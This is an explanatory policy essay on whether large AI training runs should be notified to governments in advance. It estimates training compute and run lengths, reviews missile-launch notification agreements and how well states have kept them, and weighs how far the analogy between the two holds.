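# Advance notification of large AI training runs, on the model of missile-launch notification agreements

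## What is advance notification of a training run?

Advance notification of a training run is a report to a government or an international agency that a company or state body plans to train a very large AI model. The sender submits the report before training starts and gives the expected dates and rough size of the run, but does not ask for permission.

Any agency that collects reports on large training runs has to choose whether to receive them before a run starts, while it is under way, or after it ends. One agency that could collect them is the International AI Agency that Belfield (2024) sketched in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A report sent before the run is based on a plan. One sent midway, say on the day the computation passes a set size, is based partly on the plan and partly on work already done.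 Only a report sent at the end can give the true total computation, and by then the model exists.

The main argument for early notice is that it gives others time to prepare. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, argues that outside testers could have staff ready for the day training ends and that governments would no longer learn about powerful models from company blog posts. The two main difficulties are that training dates help competitors guess release dates, and that developers change their plans, so a notice can become outdated. States already accept a similar practice for rocket launches. A 1988 agreement commits Washington and Moscow to notify each other at least 24 hours before they launch a strategic ballistic missile, and the Hague Code of Conduct asks many more states for launch notices.

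### What a training run is, and how to count its size

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In a training run, chips process an enormous amount of text or other data in batches. For each batch, they compute the model's output, measure the error and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. A large run usually repeats this for weeks or months on many thousands of chips. The term "training run" covers both creating a new model and later computation that substantially improves an existing one.

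The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform. One operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, is one FLOP (short for floating-point operation). Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed rather than the size of a run. Totals are written as powers of ten, so 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains public databases on AI computation, estimates that the largest known run, which produced Grok 4 from xAI (now SpaceXAI), used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 24 times its estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

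Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, in a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describe two ways to reach such a figure. One is to count from the design. For the common type of language model this comes down to a rule of thumb:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data

The examples here are tokens, the word fragments in which such models process text. The factor of six comes from two operations per parameter when the model makes a guess, and about four more when the chips work out the correction. The other way to estimate the total is to multiply the training time, the number of chips, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieve in practice. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the institute's guide to its own method, gives the example of a 2020 OpenAI image model that took roughly 2,500 chip-days to train. With each chip running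 at 30% of its peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second, that makes 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The design method is the useful one for advance notice because a developer chooses the size of the model and the amount of data before training, and so can state the planned total computation in advance. Outsiders have much less information. Where companies publish too little, Epoch AI infers the total from the model's test scores. When it checked this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For some models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, it gives no figure. A report from the developer would fill this gap whether it came before or after the run, but a later report would be more accurate.

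### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies to a run or a model. It would spare agencies notifications about small runs, such as student projects. The most common thresholds in law and policy are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

A rule requiring notice before training needs a trigger that exists before the model does. The planned number of operations (FLOP) is available by then, but people often discover a model's capabilities only after training, or even after release. This is a nearly decisive reason to count operations, though Belfield concedes that a rule about capabilities, which are what governments worry about, would be more direct.

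The amount of compute used in a training run is still only a proxy for risk. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper on how governments might use chips as a lever, argues that compute reporting reduces risk only as far as compute tracks risk. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say only that the size of a run is "sometimes" a proxy, and they expect that international rules may one day have to consider what happens after the main training phase. OpenAI's GPT-5 illustrates the problem. According to Epoch AI, its final training run used less compute than that of the older GPT-4.5, although its total development compute, including experiments, was probably higher. Under a threshold on single runs, the newer and stronger model would have counted as the smaller of the two.

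The level of the threshold also determines how many notices the agency receives. Belfield, writing in 2024, expected only a few companies to be capable of the largest runs, each once or twice a year, and assumed that the threshold would rise over time. If the threshold stayed fixed, the number of notices would grow. The first model that Epoch AI estimates at more than 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, in February 2025. Its extrapolation gives around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A small office could manage 30 notices, but 200 would probably need sorting before anyone read them.

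### Developers and compute providers

The developer is the company or body that decides on a training run and directs it. The compute provider is the cloud company or data-center operator whose chips do the work. Sometimes one firm is both, as when Meta uses its own Prometheus site, but often they are separate firms. In Epoch AI's table of large sites, Anthropic uses Amazon's New Carlisle data center, and OpenAI uses Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but the listed user is Anthropic, a direct competitor. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, because some developers mainly rent.

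Before a training run starts, the developer knows how large the model will be, how much data it will use, and when the team hopes to begin. The compute provider knows that a customer has reserved a great many chips for certain months, but may know little about the purpose. Once the run is underway, the provider can count the chip-hours used. A rule that requires information before the start therefore relies mainly on the developer, while the provider's records become more useful as the run goes on.

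### How long a run takes

The hardware method of counting, turned around, gives the length of a run:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × share of peak achieved)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 72 days on 200,000 chips, if each chip had a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and achieved 40% of that peak. Together the chips would perform 8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and finish the run in 6.25 million seconds. These are round numbers chosen for illustration and do not describe any company's actual run.

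The total matches Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. There may well be larger runs that nobody outside the companies has measured, because developers rarely publish these figures and training compute for leading language models is growing roughly fivefold a year. The chip speed is that of Nvidia's H100. *NVIDIA H100 SXM vs NVIDIA B100 Full Specs*, a hardware comparison page, lists it as 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. The chip is about twice as fast at 8-bit precision, so a developer who trained that way could finish sooner. The 40% is the middle of the 30–50% range that Epoch AI calls typical for large runs. Chips lose the rest mostly while waiting for data from memory or from one another.

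The number of chips is the input that has become most outdated. Epoch AI measures sites in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the mix of chips installed. On that measure, the largest single site had 200,000 in February 2025 and about 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) put Abilene at 764,000 in late October. The same revision added 100,800 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips and raised the site's total by 255,000 H100 equivalents, or about two and a half per chip. A chip count in a notification therefore means little unless the sender also names the chip.

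A big site does not imply an equally big run, though. Epoch AI warns in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that operators can split a data center among many jobs and users. The example is best read as a run that was very large by 2025 standards, but that several sites could now each run on a fraction of their chips.

The table applies the formula to some other cases, with every chip at H100 speed.

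| Case | Total FLOP | Chips | Share of peak | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 200,000 | 40% | 72 days |
| Same run, chips less busy | 5 × 10²⁶ | 200,000 | 30% | 96 days |
| Same run, chips busier | 5 × 10²⁶ | 200,000 | 50% | 58 days |
| Same run, all of a top site of May 2026 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 760,000 | 40% | 19 days |
| Run five times larger, same top site | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 760,000 | 40% | 95 days |
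| Run the size of GPT-4's, example cluster | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 200,000 | 40% | 3 days |

Ordinary uncertainty about how heavily the chips will be used can shift the end date by more than a month. A run as large as GPT-4's, a frontier model in 2023, would in theory take three days on the example cluster. If the threshold were low enough to cover such a run and the rule required a report within a week of the start, the agency might not hear about the run until after it had finished.

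The biggest runs have not been getting shorter, because developers have used their extra chips to train larger models. Epoch AI finds that training time for leading language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expects this growth to reach a limit because hardware and training methods keep improving, so a developer would do better to start later with better tools than to commit to a very long run. Its median estimate for the longest run worth doing is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. The runs that would interest an agency most are therefore likely to last some weeks to some months, and notice at the start could arrive at most that much earlier than a report at the end. Notice before the start would add whatever lead time the rule requires.

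### Notices, licences, safety assessments and incident alerts

In arguments about reporting rules, a notice is most easily confused with a licence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require licences for runs above what it calls the Monitored Threshold. Inspectors would check that the training code uses only techniques from an approved list, and would have to approve the run in writing before it could begin. If they did not answer, the run could not start, whereas a developer who only has to send a notice can begin training on the planned day without a reply.

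Rocket launches can involve both advance approval and notification. Belfield gives them as an example of an activity that regulators must approve in advance, but a state that notifies other states of a launch is not asking for their consent.

Both, however, share the weakness of depending on the developer's own forecast. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation in the United States, identifies understating the planned compute as the main way to train above the reporting threshold without the regulator's knowledge. A developer could evade a notice rule the same way.

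A safety assessment, unlike a notice, addresses whether the run is acceptably safe. In Belfield's version, the developer would submit a structured argument that it is, with evidence about the model's expected capabilities, details of security and a plan for testing. A notice can be accurate even if the run it describes is reckless. Belfield also treats the instruments as stages in which companies first notify, later submit risk assessments, and eventually might need regulators' approval for particular runs. A company that dislikes licensing will see notice as the first step towards it, and Belfield's account gives it some reason to. A notice rule does not require the later steps, but an agency that already receives plans in advance is well placed to start judging them.

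An incident alert reports that something has gone wrong, such as a theft of the model or a near miss in testing, so it can't be scheduled in advance. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) lists incident reports, safety cases and the "pre-registration" of large training runs as separate measures. Suppose that on day 40 of the example run, intruders copied the half-trained model. The developer would have to send an alert whether or not it had sent a notice two months before. With the earlier notice, the agency could match the alert to a run, know which developer to call, and estimate how much training the stolen copy had had.

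## How do missile-launch notifications work, and have states kept to them?

In a launch notification, one state tells others that it is about to launch a missile or space rocket, mainly so that they don't mistake a test for an attack. The 1988 US-Soviet agreement became the model for later ones, and the United States and Russia still appear to follow it. India and Pakistan have a similar agreement, as do Russia and China, and 145 states subscribe to the looser Hague Code of Conduct. Compliance with the Code and with the Indian-Pakistani agreement has been patchy. China has so far refused a standing arrangement with the United States.

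### Why a test launch can look like an attack

A ballistic missile flies the same way in a test as in an attack. Its engines burn for the first few minutes, and then it coasts to its target, mostly through space. Satellites can detect the heat of the launch and radars can track the flight, but neither can show whether the missile carries a nuclear warhead or a dummy. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about half an hour to reach another continent, and a missile from a submarine close to the coast can take much less. Leaders who fear losing their own missiles on the ground would have only minutes to decide whether to fire them.

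The best-known scare came in January 1995, when the Russian military mistook a scientific rocket launched from the Norwegian coast for a possible American attack. President Boris Yeltsin reportedly activated his nuclear briefcase to prepare for a retaliatory strike (Bleek 2001, *U.S., Russia Sign Missile- and Space-Launch Notification Deal*). He stood down only after radar operators calculated that the rocket would not land in Russia. The 1988 agreement did not apply, because the rocket was not a strategic missile. By most accounts, Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but the message never reached the radar crews.

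When a launch notification reaches the crew watching for missiles, they can compare it with what they detect. Suppose Washington has told Moscow to expect a missile from California on Tuesday, landing in a marked area of the Pacific. On Tuesday a Russian satellite detects a launch from California. If the missile's path fits the marked area, the crew can treat it as the test. The match isn't proof, since a state could announce a test and then attack. But an attacker trying to destroy the other side's missiles would need far more than one launch, on quite different paths, and notice of a single test would not explain those.

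### From 1971 to 1988

The rule took 17 years to reach its present form. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study of launch notification for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, traces the effort to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The crisis led to a hotline between Washington and Moscow in 1963 and later to talks on preventing accidental war.

The United States and the Soviet Union first promised each other notice of missile launches in the Accident Measures Agreement of 1971. It covered only launches that would leave the sender's territory in the direction of the other country, so a Soviet missile flown entirely within the Soviet Union needed no notice. France and Britain later signed similar agreements with Moscow, but these did not require notice of launches.

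A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea helped a little. Under it, each side warns ships and aircraft three to five days before doing anything dangerous on or over the high seas, including landing a missile there. The warnings close off an area for a set time, but they need not identify the hazard, as the U.S. Department of State notes in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1988), its edition of the later launch agreement. A radar crew may therefore not learn from them that a missile is coming.

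SALT II, a 1979 treaty on strategic weapons, would have gone further by requiring each side to announce any launch of several ICBMs together and any single ICBM launch that would go beyond its territory. It required no notice of missiles launched from submarines. President Jimmy Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so it never took effect.

In 1982 President Ronald Reagan proposed notice of every launch of an ICBM or submarine-launched ballistic missile, whatever its direction. The Soviet Union would discuss such steps only as part of a full arms treaty, and the talks broke off at the end of 1983. After talks resumed under Mikhail Gorbachev, negotiators wrote launch notices into the draft of START, a treaty to reduce strategic weapons. In May 1988 the United States suggested a separate agreement on notices alone. The Soviets agreed, and because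 the draft procedures already existed, the two foreign ministers were able to sign it in Moscow on 31 May, at least three years before START was ready to sign in 1991.

### The 1988 agreement, article by article

The agreement has six short articles. The main duty, in Article I, is to notify the other side at least 24 hours before any launch of a strategic ballistic missile (an ICBM or a submarine-launched ballistic missile). The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. The duty now covers launches in any direction, including those that stay inside the sender's own territory. It does not cover shorter-range land-based missiles, cruise missiles or ordinary space rockets.

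Launch notices go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that the two governments agreed to set up in 1987. Translators and technical experts staff them. The centers also came to handle most of the two countries' other arms-control notifications, so their staff use the channel routinely and not only in a crisis.

Under Article II, a notice is valid for four days, counting from the launch date it gives. The sender need not send another message if it postpones the launch within those four days or cancels it. A notice for 10 March would thus cover a launch up to 13 March, if the stated date counts as the first day. For a later launch, the sender would have to give a new notice, again at least 24 hours ahead. The other side may therefore spend four days expecting a launch that never happens, but a cancelled test causes no alarm. The exemption doesn't cover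 a change of impact area, so a sender that moved the target would presumably have to send a corrected notice.

Article III sets out how precise the notice must be. For a launch from land, it must name the launch area. For a launch from a submarine, it need only name a quadrant (roughly a quarter) of the ocean, or a body of water such as a sea or bay. This keeps the submarine's position secret, which its usefulness mostly depends on. The notice must also give geographic coordinates for the impact area, either of its corners or of the centre of a circle with a stated radius. The sender decides how large that area is.

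Article IV provides for consultations, when both sides agree to hold them, on how the agreement is working and on possible amendments. Article V leaves their duties under other agreements unchanged. Article VI brought the agreement into force on the day of signature and set no end date. Either side can leave with 12 months' written notice.

The notifying state does not have to reveal the type of missile, the hour of launch, the purpose of the test or its result. The agreement sets up no joint office and requires no inspections or post-launch reports. Each side can still detect most breaches, because its own satellites and radars would show an unannounced launch.

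START I also required a notice to name the missile type and the radio frequencies for its telemetry, the measurements a missile sends back about its speed, height and guidance. Those rules lapsed in December 2009, but the 1988 agreement stayed in force, as did a companion agreement of 1989 on advance notice of large strategic exercises.

### How the later agreements differ

Later agreements changed the deadlines, which missiles were covered and the reporting after a launch. The table lists these agreements by date and follows Alberque and colleagues for the three later bilateral ones.

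| Agreement | Launches covered | When notice is due | How long it holds | Report after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet agreement, 1988 | All ICBMs and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | At least 24 hours ahead | 4 days | None |
| US-Russian memorandum, December 2000 (never in operation) | Ballistic missiles above a 500 km threshold; space launches | 24 hours to 30 days before the window | 4 days, with extension at one hour's notice | Within 48 hours |
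| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Ballistic missiles and space rockets, without a firm definition | Before launch, no set deadline | Sender states a window | Yearly figures only |
| India-Pakistan agreement, 2005 | Tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | At least 72 hours before the window | 5 days | None |
| Russia-China agreement, 2009 | Ballistic missiles with a range over 2,000 km, in certain directions; space rockets | 24 hours to 30 days ahead | 14 days | Within 48 hours |

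Negotiators built flexibility into the memorandum of December 2000. If bad weather held up a launch until the end of the four-day window, the sender could extend the window at one hour's notice instead of starting again with a new 24-hour wait. A single notice could cover several launches in the same window. Within 48 hours of a launch, the sender had to file a closing report confirming what had taken place. This report is more useful when a notice covers several missiles, because without it the receiver may not know how many have flown and how many are still to come.

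A Russian Foreign Ministry factsheet, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy as *US-Russia MOU on Missile Launches* (2000), described the memorandum as widening the scope of notification, but accounts differ on how far. A US official involved in the talks told reporters that it covered missiles with a range or maximum altitude above 500 km, while Alberque and colleagues write that both must exceed 500 km. The official also said that states could exempt combat launches and make exceptions for space launches, for example on grounds of national security. The 1988 agreement, by contrast, applies to "any launch" of a strategic missile and contains no exemption for war.

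The October 2005 agreement between India and Pakistan requires notice of missile tests and limits where the missiles may fly. Launch sites and flight paths must be at least 40 km from the border and from the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and missiles must land at least 75 km from both. The two countries send notices through their foreign ministries and embassies, and each also warns ships and aircraft. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles, and it covers submarine-launched missiles only when they are tested on land or from a surfaced submarine. It also allows several launches in one window, which could make the country receiving the notice worry that an attack might follow a real test.

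Russia wanted the 2009 agreement with China because China fires most of its test ICBMs north or northeast, towards Russia. China therefore gives notice only of longer-range missiles that it fires west, northwest, north or northeast, and Russia gives notice only of those it fires in a matching set of directions towards China. The two governments keep all notices confidential and meet at least once a year. In 2020 they extended the agreement to December 2030.

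Each side could also skip notice of one launch in the first five years, and has been able to skip two a year since. This exemption probably made the agreement easier for China to accept, but it weakens the agreement's purpose. If Russian radar picks up a Chinese missile without notice, the crew cannot tell whether China has used an exemption or something is wrong. Alberque and colleagues also doubt that launch direction will mean much in future, because in 2021 China tested a system that could reach Russia even when launched in the opposite direction.

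The Hague Code is broader and much less exact. Under its full text, SIPRI's *The International Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (2002), subscribers should announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets. The notice should include the generic class of the vehicle, the planned launch window, the launch area and the planned direction, which is less informative than the impact coordinates in the 1988 agreement. Each state also declares annually an outline of its missile and space-launch policies and the number of vehicles it launched in each class the year before. Members take all decisions by consensus.

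The Code is politically binding but is not a treaty, and subscribers upload their documents to an online platform that Austria runs, according to nonproliferation.eu, a website that follows the Code. The same site's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* adds that the Code encourages early notice but sets no clear deadline and does not firmly define which missiles and rockets count. A subscriber could therefore announce a launch an hour ahead and claim to have complied. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, notes that the Code has no inspections or sanctions.

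Membership of the Hague Code of Conduct has grown from 93 states in 2002 to 145, according to nonproliferation.eu's *About HCoC*. Qatar became the 145th in March 2024. China, North Korea, Pakistan, Iran, Israel, Egypt and Syria are among the states that have not joined, so the Code doesn't cover several of the countries whose launches most worry their neighbours.

### Has the 1988 agreement held?

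The 1988 agreement has had no reported disruptions since it came into force, according to Alberque and colleagues. That period includes the end of the Soviet Union, the collapse of several arms treaties and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The hardest test of the 1988 agreement came with the end of New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons. Russia stopped implementing New START on 28 February 2023, but its Foreign Ministry said that October that it was still sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. The US State Department wrote in April 2025 that the agreement remained in force independently of New START. Because the two countries had signed it separately, the duty to give notice did not end when New START failed.

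The evidence of compliance is weaker for the months since New START expired on 5 February 2026. Neither the United States nor Russia has accused the other of breaching the 1988 agreement, and Alberque and colleagues infer from this that both still comply. The inference is reasonable, because each side can see the other's launches and the United States has publicly accused Russia of violating other agreements. But governments keep most compliance information secret and may have reasons to stay silent about a missed notice. A nonproliferation.eu page on a diplomatic statement of August 2026 also describes both countries as fulfilling the agreement, though it does not list individual notices.

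In November 2024 Russia notified the United States before it fired an Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Although the United States was arming Ukraine, Russia evidently still wanted to make sure that American radar crews did not misread the launch. The case is less useful as evidence of compliance, because Russia may have had no duty to send the notice. The 1988 agreement covers only intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, and analysts generally class the Oreshnik as intermediate-range.

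### The joint centre that never opened

After the Norwegian rocket scare, Washington and Moscow tried to go well beyond notifying each other of launches. In 1998 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share information from their early-warning systems. The *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement* (2000), printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, set out the two countries' agreement that June to create a shared centre for this work. Its preamble refers to the need to limit the consequences of a false warning of missile attack.

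The Joint Data Exchange Center was to be in Moscow and operate around the clock. It would have had 16 American and 19 Russian staff, plus 62 Russian support staff. In the first phase, each country would report ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles that its own warning systems had detected. Later phases would add shorter-range missiles, and the two sides would also share data on launches by other countries. The center would have let officers from both countries check an alarm against the other side's data while the missile was still in the air. The December 2000 memorandum on notices was meant to feed into this system.

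Neither came into operation. The Bush administration, which took office in 2001, gave priority to missile defence, and the two sides also disagreed over funding, tax and legal liability. Russia then refused to implement the December memorandum while the United States went ahead with missile-defence plans in Europe. Negotiations continued under President Obama but made little progress. The two sides gave up after Russia violated the INF Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles.

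### Patchy compliance elsewhere

The failure of the December memorandum also damaged the Hague Code. The United States had supervised the first draft of the Code, but in 2002 it tied its participation to progress on the memorandum with Russia. It sent no launch notices under the Code for more than seven years. Russia began sending them in 2004 and stopped in 2008, citing American non-compliance as one reason. The United States began sending notices in June 2010, partly to encourage Russia to resume.

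According to Alberque and colleagues, it is impossible to tell from open sources whether either country has complied consistently since then. Subscribers keep the notices confidential, and the public statements from their meetings have become less detailed. Although membership is public, outsiders cannot tell how many notices are missing. This is a weakness because the system has no inspections, and public embarrassment is one of the few penalties it could impose.

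Recent meetings have focused on the use and spread of missiles. nonproliferation.eu's *Jordan takes over the Chairmanship of the HCoC* (2026) reports that at the annual meeting in Vienna on 28-29 May 2026, subscribers expressed deep concern about both, and the European Union condemned Russian missile strikes on Ukraine. Jordan took over the chair from Uruguay with the task of bringing in more members. *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation (HCOC)*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says Japan also called on existing members to implement the Code better.

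On 11 August 2026 the United States and forty other countries made a joint statement on launch notices at the Conference on Disarmament, according to nonproliferation.eu. In the site's account of the debate, a country outside the Code criticized the US's own practice, so the argument that Russia used in 2008 is evidently still being made.

India and Pakistan have kept their 2005 agreement in place through repeated crises, but each complains that the other has failed to announce launches. Officials in New Delhi and Islamabad made these complaints in interviews with a researcher between 2022 and 2025. The complaints are hard to check, and the agreement's exclusions leave room for honest disagreement about which tests needed notice.

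The agreement did not cover the most serious recent missile incident between the two countries. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 km into Pakistani airspace and crashed. India did not use its hotlines to warn Pakistan and took 48 hours to acknowledge the launch. Some Pakistani leaders still believe the launch was deliberate.

Alberque and colleagues mention India's accidental BrahMos launch when discussing poor compliance, but the launch did not break the notification rule. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles, and India could not have given 72 hours' notice of an accident. Pakistan needed an immediate alert once the missile was in the air, but India did not use the telephone lines between the two countries to give one.

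### Why China has refused a standing agreement with Washington

China has never agreed to give the United States regular notice of its missile tests. Like other countries, it warns ships and aircraft before many missile tests and space launches. But these warnings are for safety and often give only a closed area and a time.

China's main objection appears to be that advance notice would help American intelligence. With a day's warning, the United States could move ships, aircraft and sensors into position to record the test. A series of notices could also reveal how often China tests and how its mobile missile units operate. China relies heavily on missiles that it moves by road and hides, and it has long had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States or Russia, so Chinese officials argue that the same transparency rule would harm China more than either of them.

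Because of its geography, China has less reason to accept that drawback. It does not normally test missiles eastwards over the Pacific, and American tests there do not threaten its territory, so neither country has the problem Russia had with Chinese missiles flying towards it. Alberque and colleagues suggest that China may also not want to draw attention to the number of its tests, which in 2021 exceeded the rest of the world's combined. They also suggest that it fears safety arrangements would encourage the United States to take more risks near China's coast.

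Chinese officials object that established missile powers wrote the Hague Code and neglected developing countries that want space programmes. They would prefer to discuss the subject at the United Nations. In unofficial talks, Chinese participants have also said that launch notices should come only as part of wider arms control.

China's public warnings only partly weaken the intelligence objection. They already tell American forces where to look, and Alberque and colleagues think China could eventually accept that formal notices would differ little in practice from what it already does. But a warning to ships need not identify the missile, and under a standing agreement China would lose the choice of when to say more. China has also treated reports before and after an event differently. Under a UN convention on space objects, it supplies full lists of its space launches, but only afterwards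 and every two years.

China did make an exception on 25 September 2024, when it fired an ICBM more than 11,000 km into the Pacific, its first such test over that ocean since 1980. China said it had notified "relevant countries" beforehand, and reports named the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. Polynesia complained that it had received no notice. China was probably more open this time because the test was unusual for it and likely to alarm the region.

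Alberque and colleagues see the 2024 notice as an opening for a formal agreement. It shows that China can notify Washington in advance when it sees an advantage in doing so. But China chose the occasion and the recipients, and took on no duty to do it again. Even with Russia, a partner, an agreement took years of Russian pressure and came with exemptions.

### Do modest agreements last longer?

Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, narrow and clearly defined agreements tend to last, while broader and more intrusive systems often fail. Much of the record fits this conclusion. The 1988 agreement has lasted 38 years, and the Indian-Pakistani and Russian-Chinese agreements are still in force. Of the broader efforts, the Joint Data Exchange Center never opened, and a 1999 Russian proposal for a worldwide system with security guarantees and an international monitoring centre was never adopted.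 NATO and Russia shared radar data on aircraft for a few years, but abandoned the project in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea.

These are very few cases, though, and the failures had causes other than intrusiveness. The December 2000 memorandum and the Russia-China agreement both call for notice between 24 hours and 30 days ahead and a report within 48 hours of the launch. Russia and China signed their agreement in 2009 and have had it in force since late 2010, so these terms were evidently not too demanding. Their agreement is narrower in other ways, with its list of directions and its permitted omissions, but it also had no joint centre attached and no dispute over missile defence to delay it.

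START I's rules on sharing telemetry went well beyond giving a launch date and an impact area, since the data revealed how a missile performed in flight. The rules still stayed in force until December 2009. Two rivals can accept quite intrusive measures as part of a bargain they both want.

The Hague Code asks very little of states, yet its compliance record is poor. A clear deadline and clear definitions would probably help, but they wouldn't guarantee compliance. The Indian-Pakistani agreement specifies distances down to the kilometre, and officials on both sides still complain of missing notices. An agreement's age is also poor evidence that its members send every notice, since it may survive for decades simply because staying in takes little effort and leaving would cause a row.

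Alberque and colleagues also write that success depends less on technical design than on political willingness to reduce risks. The record supports this claim better than it supports the general rule about modest agreements. The three bilateral agreements in force link neighbours or rivals with reason to watch each other's missiles, and each government benefits from having its own tests understood. The Hague Code's request for notices also covers states that have no such concern about one another.

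A narrow design still helps, mainly because it gives the parties less to disagree about. The 1988 agreement needed only a short message sent through two existing offices that also did other work. The joint centre needed a building, a budget, and an agreement on tax and liability for nearly a hundred staff, and each of these gave an unwilling government another reason to delay.

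## How far does a training run resemble a missile launch?

A training run resembles a missile launch in that its organisers plan it, so they can announce roughly when it will start and how big it will be. The two are much less alike in the ways that make launch notices work. Notice of a run is less urgent, because a launch can look like an attack while a run threatens nobody on its first day. It also reveals more, because outsiders may never detect a run, whereas any country with the right satellites will see a launch anyway. The organiser of a run is also usually a company rather than a government.

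A training run resembles a large military exercise more closely than a missile launch, because armed forces plan exercises well ahead and they last for days or weeks. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in 1989 to notify each other of such exercises.

| | Missile launch | Strategic exercise | Large training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries it out | Armed forces | Armed forces | Mostly companies |
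| How long it lasts | Under an hour | Days to weeks | Weeks to months |
| What a rival may fear | An attack under way | Preparation for an attack | A secret or decisive model |
| Time to correct the mistake | Minutes | Days | Weeks or more |
| Visible without notice | Yes, to early-warning satellites | Mostly | The site often, the run perhaps not |

### What mistake could a notice prevent?

A launch notice helps a warning crew that has only minutes to decide whether it is seeing an attack. Nothing on the first day of a training run calls for such a quick decision. A new model's parameters start out more or less random, so the model can do nothing useful or harmful for some time. A government that misread the start of a run would have weeks to ask about it.

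Notice of a training run could prevent a slower mistake than notice of a missile launch could. Suppose a government sees from satellite images that a rival's new data center has gone to full power, and hears rumours of a military project there. It might conclude that the rival is secretly training a model that will give the rival a lasting advantage. It could then rush its own run with less safety testing, or try to steal the model or sabotage the site. If the rival had announced a commercial run of about that size for about that date, the government would at least have a more ordinary explanation to check.

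There is little evidence that governments have such fears and would act on them. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes many crises that began with a misunderstanding, including one in 1988, when the crew of an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down. But these examples involve older technologies, and the paper calls the risks from large AI models "nascent or empirically unconfirmed". No government is publicly known to have come close to using force over a training run.

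The American "missile gap" of the late 1950s is probably a better guide than the airliner. Many American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles much faster than the United States, which helped to justify a large American build-up. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had far fewer missiles than forecast. A mistake about a rival's programme that develops over years can evidently contribute to an arms race.

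Notice of Soviet test launches would not have corrected that mistake, because Americans were worried about missiles they could not see. Notice of training runs has the same weakness. A radar crew sees nearly every launch, so it can spot one that wasn't announced. But if outsiders can't detect training runs, an honest notice about one run doesn't rule out a second, secret one.

A notice could even cause alarm. It gives the planned size of the run, but the sender can't yet know what the model will be able to do. A government told that its rival is about to start a run five times larger than any before would have a new reason to worry and little to reassure it.

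Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggests a more direct remedy, in which the United States or China would share its analysis of specific military systems, particularly AI, including how dangerous it thinks they are. The other side could then correct wrong assumptions. Such a conversation would address the fear itself, whereas a notice gives only a date and a number. The two could be combined, since a notice would give officials something definite to ask about.

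### A late report still has some value

A launch has an exact start and is over in under an hour, so a message that arrives two hours late can't prevent a false alarm. The start of a training run is harder to define. Engineers usually test smaller versions first, they may restart after a failure, and they may resume training a finished model months later. A notification rule would have to specify which of these counts as the start.

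A late report also loses much less of its value for a training run than for a missile launch. In the earlier example of a 72-day run, a report on day three would leave 69 days to correct a rival's misunderstanding of it. If preventing misunderstandings were the only aim, a report at the start would do nearly as well as one a month before. The missile agreements therefore don't by themselves justify asking for notice before training. The case for earlier notice has to depend on what others could do with the extra weeks, such as preparing to test the model.

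After training, the developer tests and adjusts the model, then releases it or keeps it for internal use. Any harm may come months after the chips have been reassigned to other work. A government worried about how the model will be used may care more about the release date than the day training began.

### Armed forces and companies

A government knows beforehand when its navy will fire a missile, but it may not know what a company within its borders plans to train. Shoker and colleagues note that companies and other private organizations develop most large AI models, and that policymakers who are unaware of capabilities in their own country will struggle to give assurances to other states. A state that promised to notify others of training runs would first need to require its developers to report them. If a developer then hid a run, the state would break its promise without knowing, and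 its rivals might not believe that it hadn't known.

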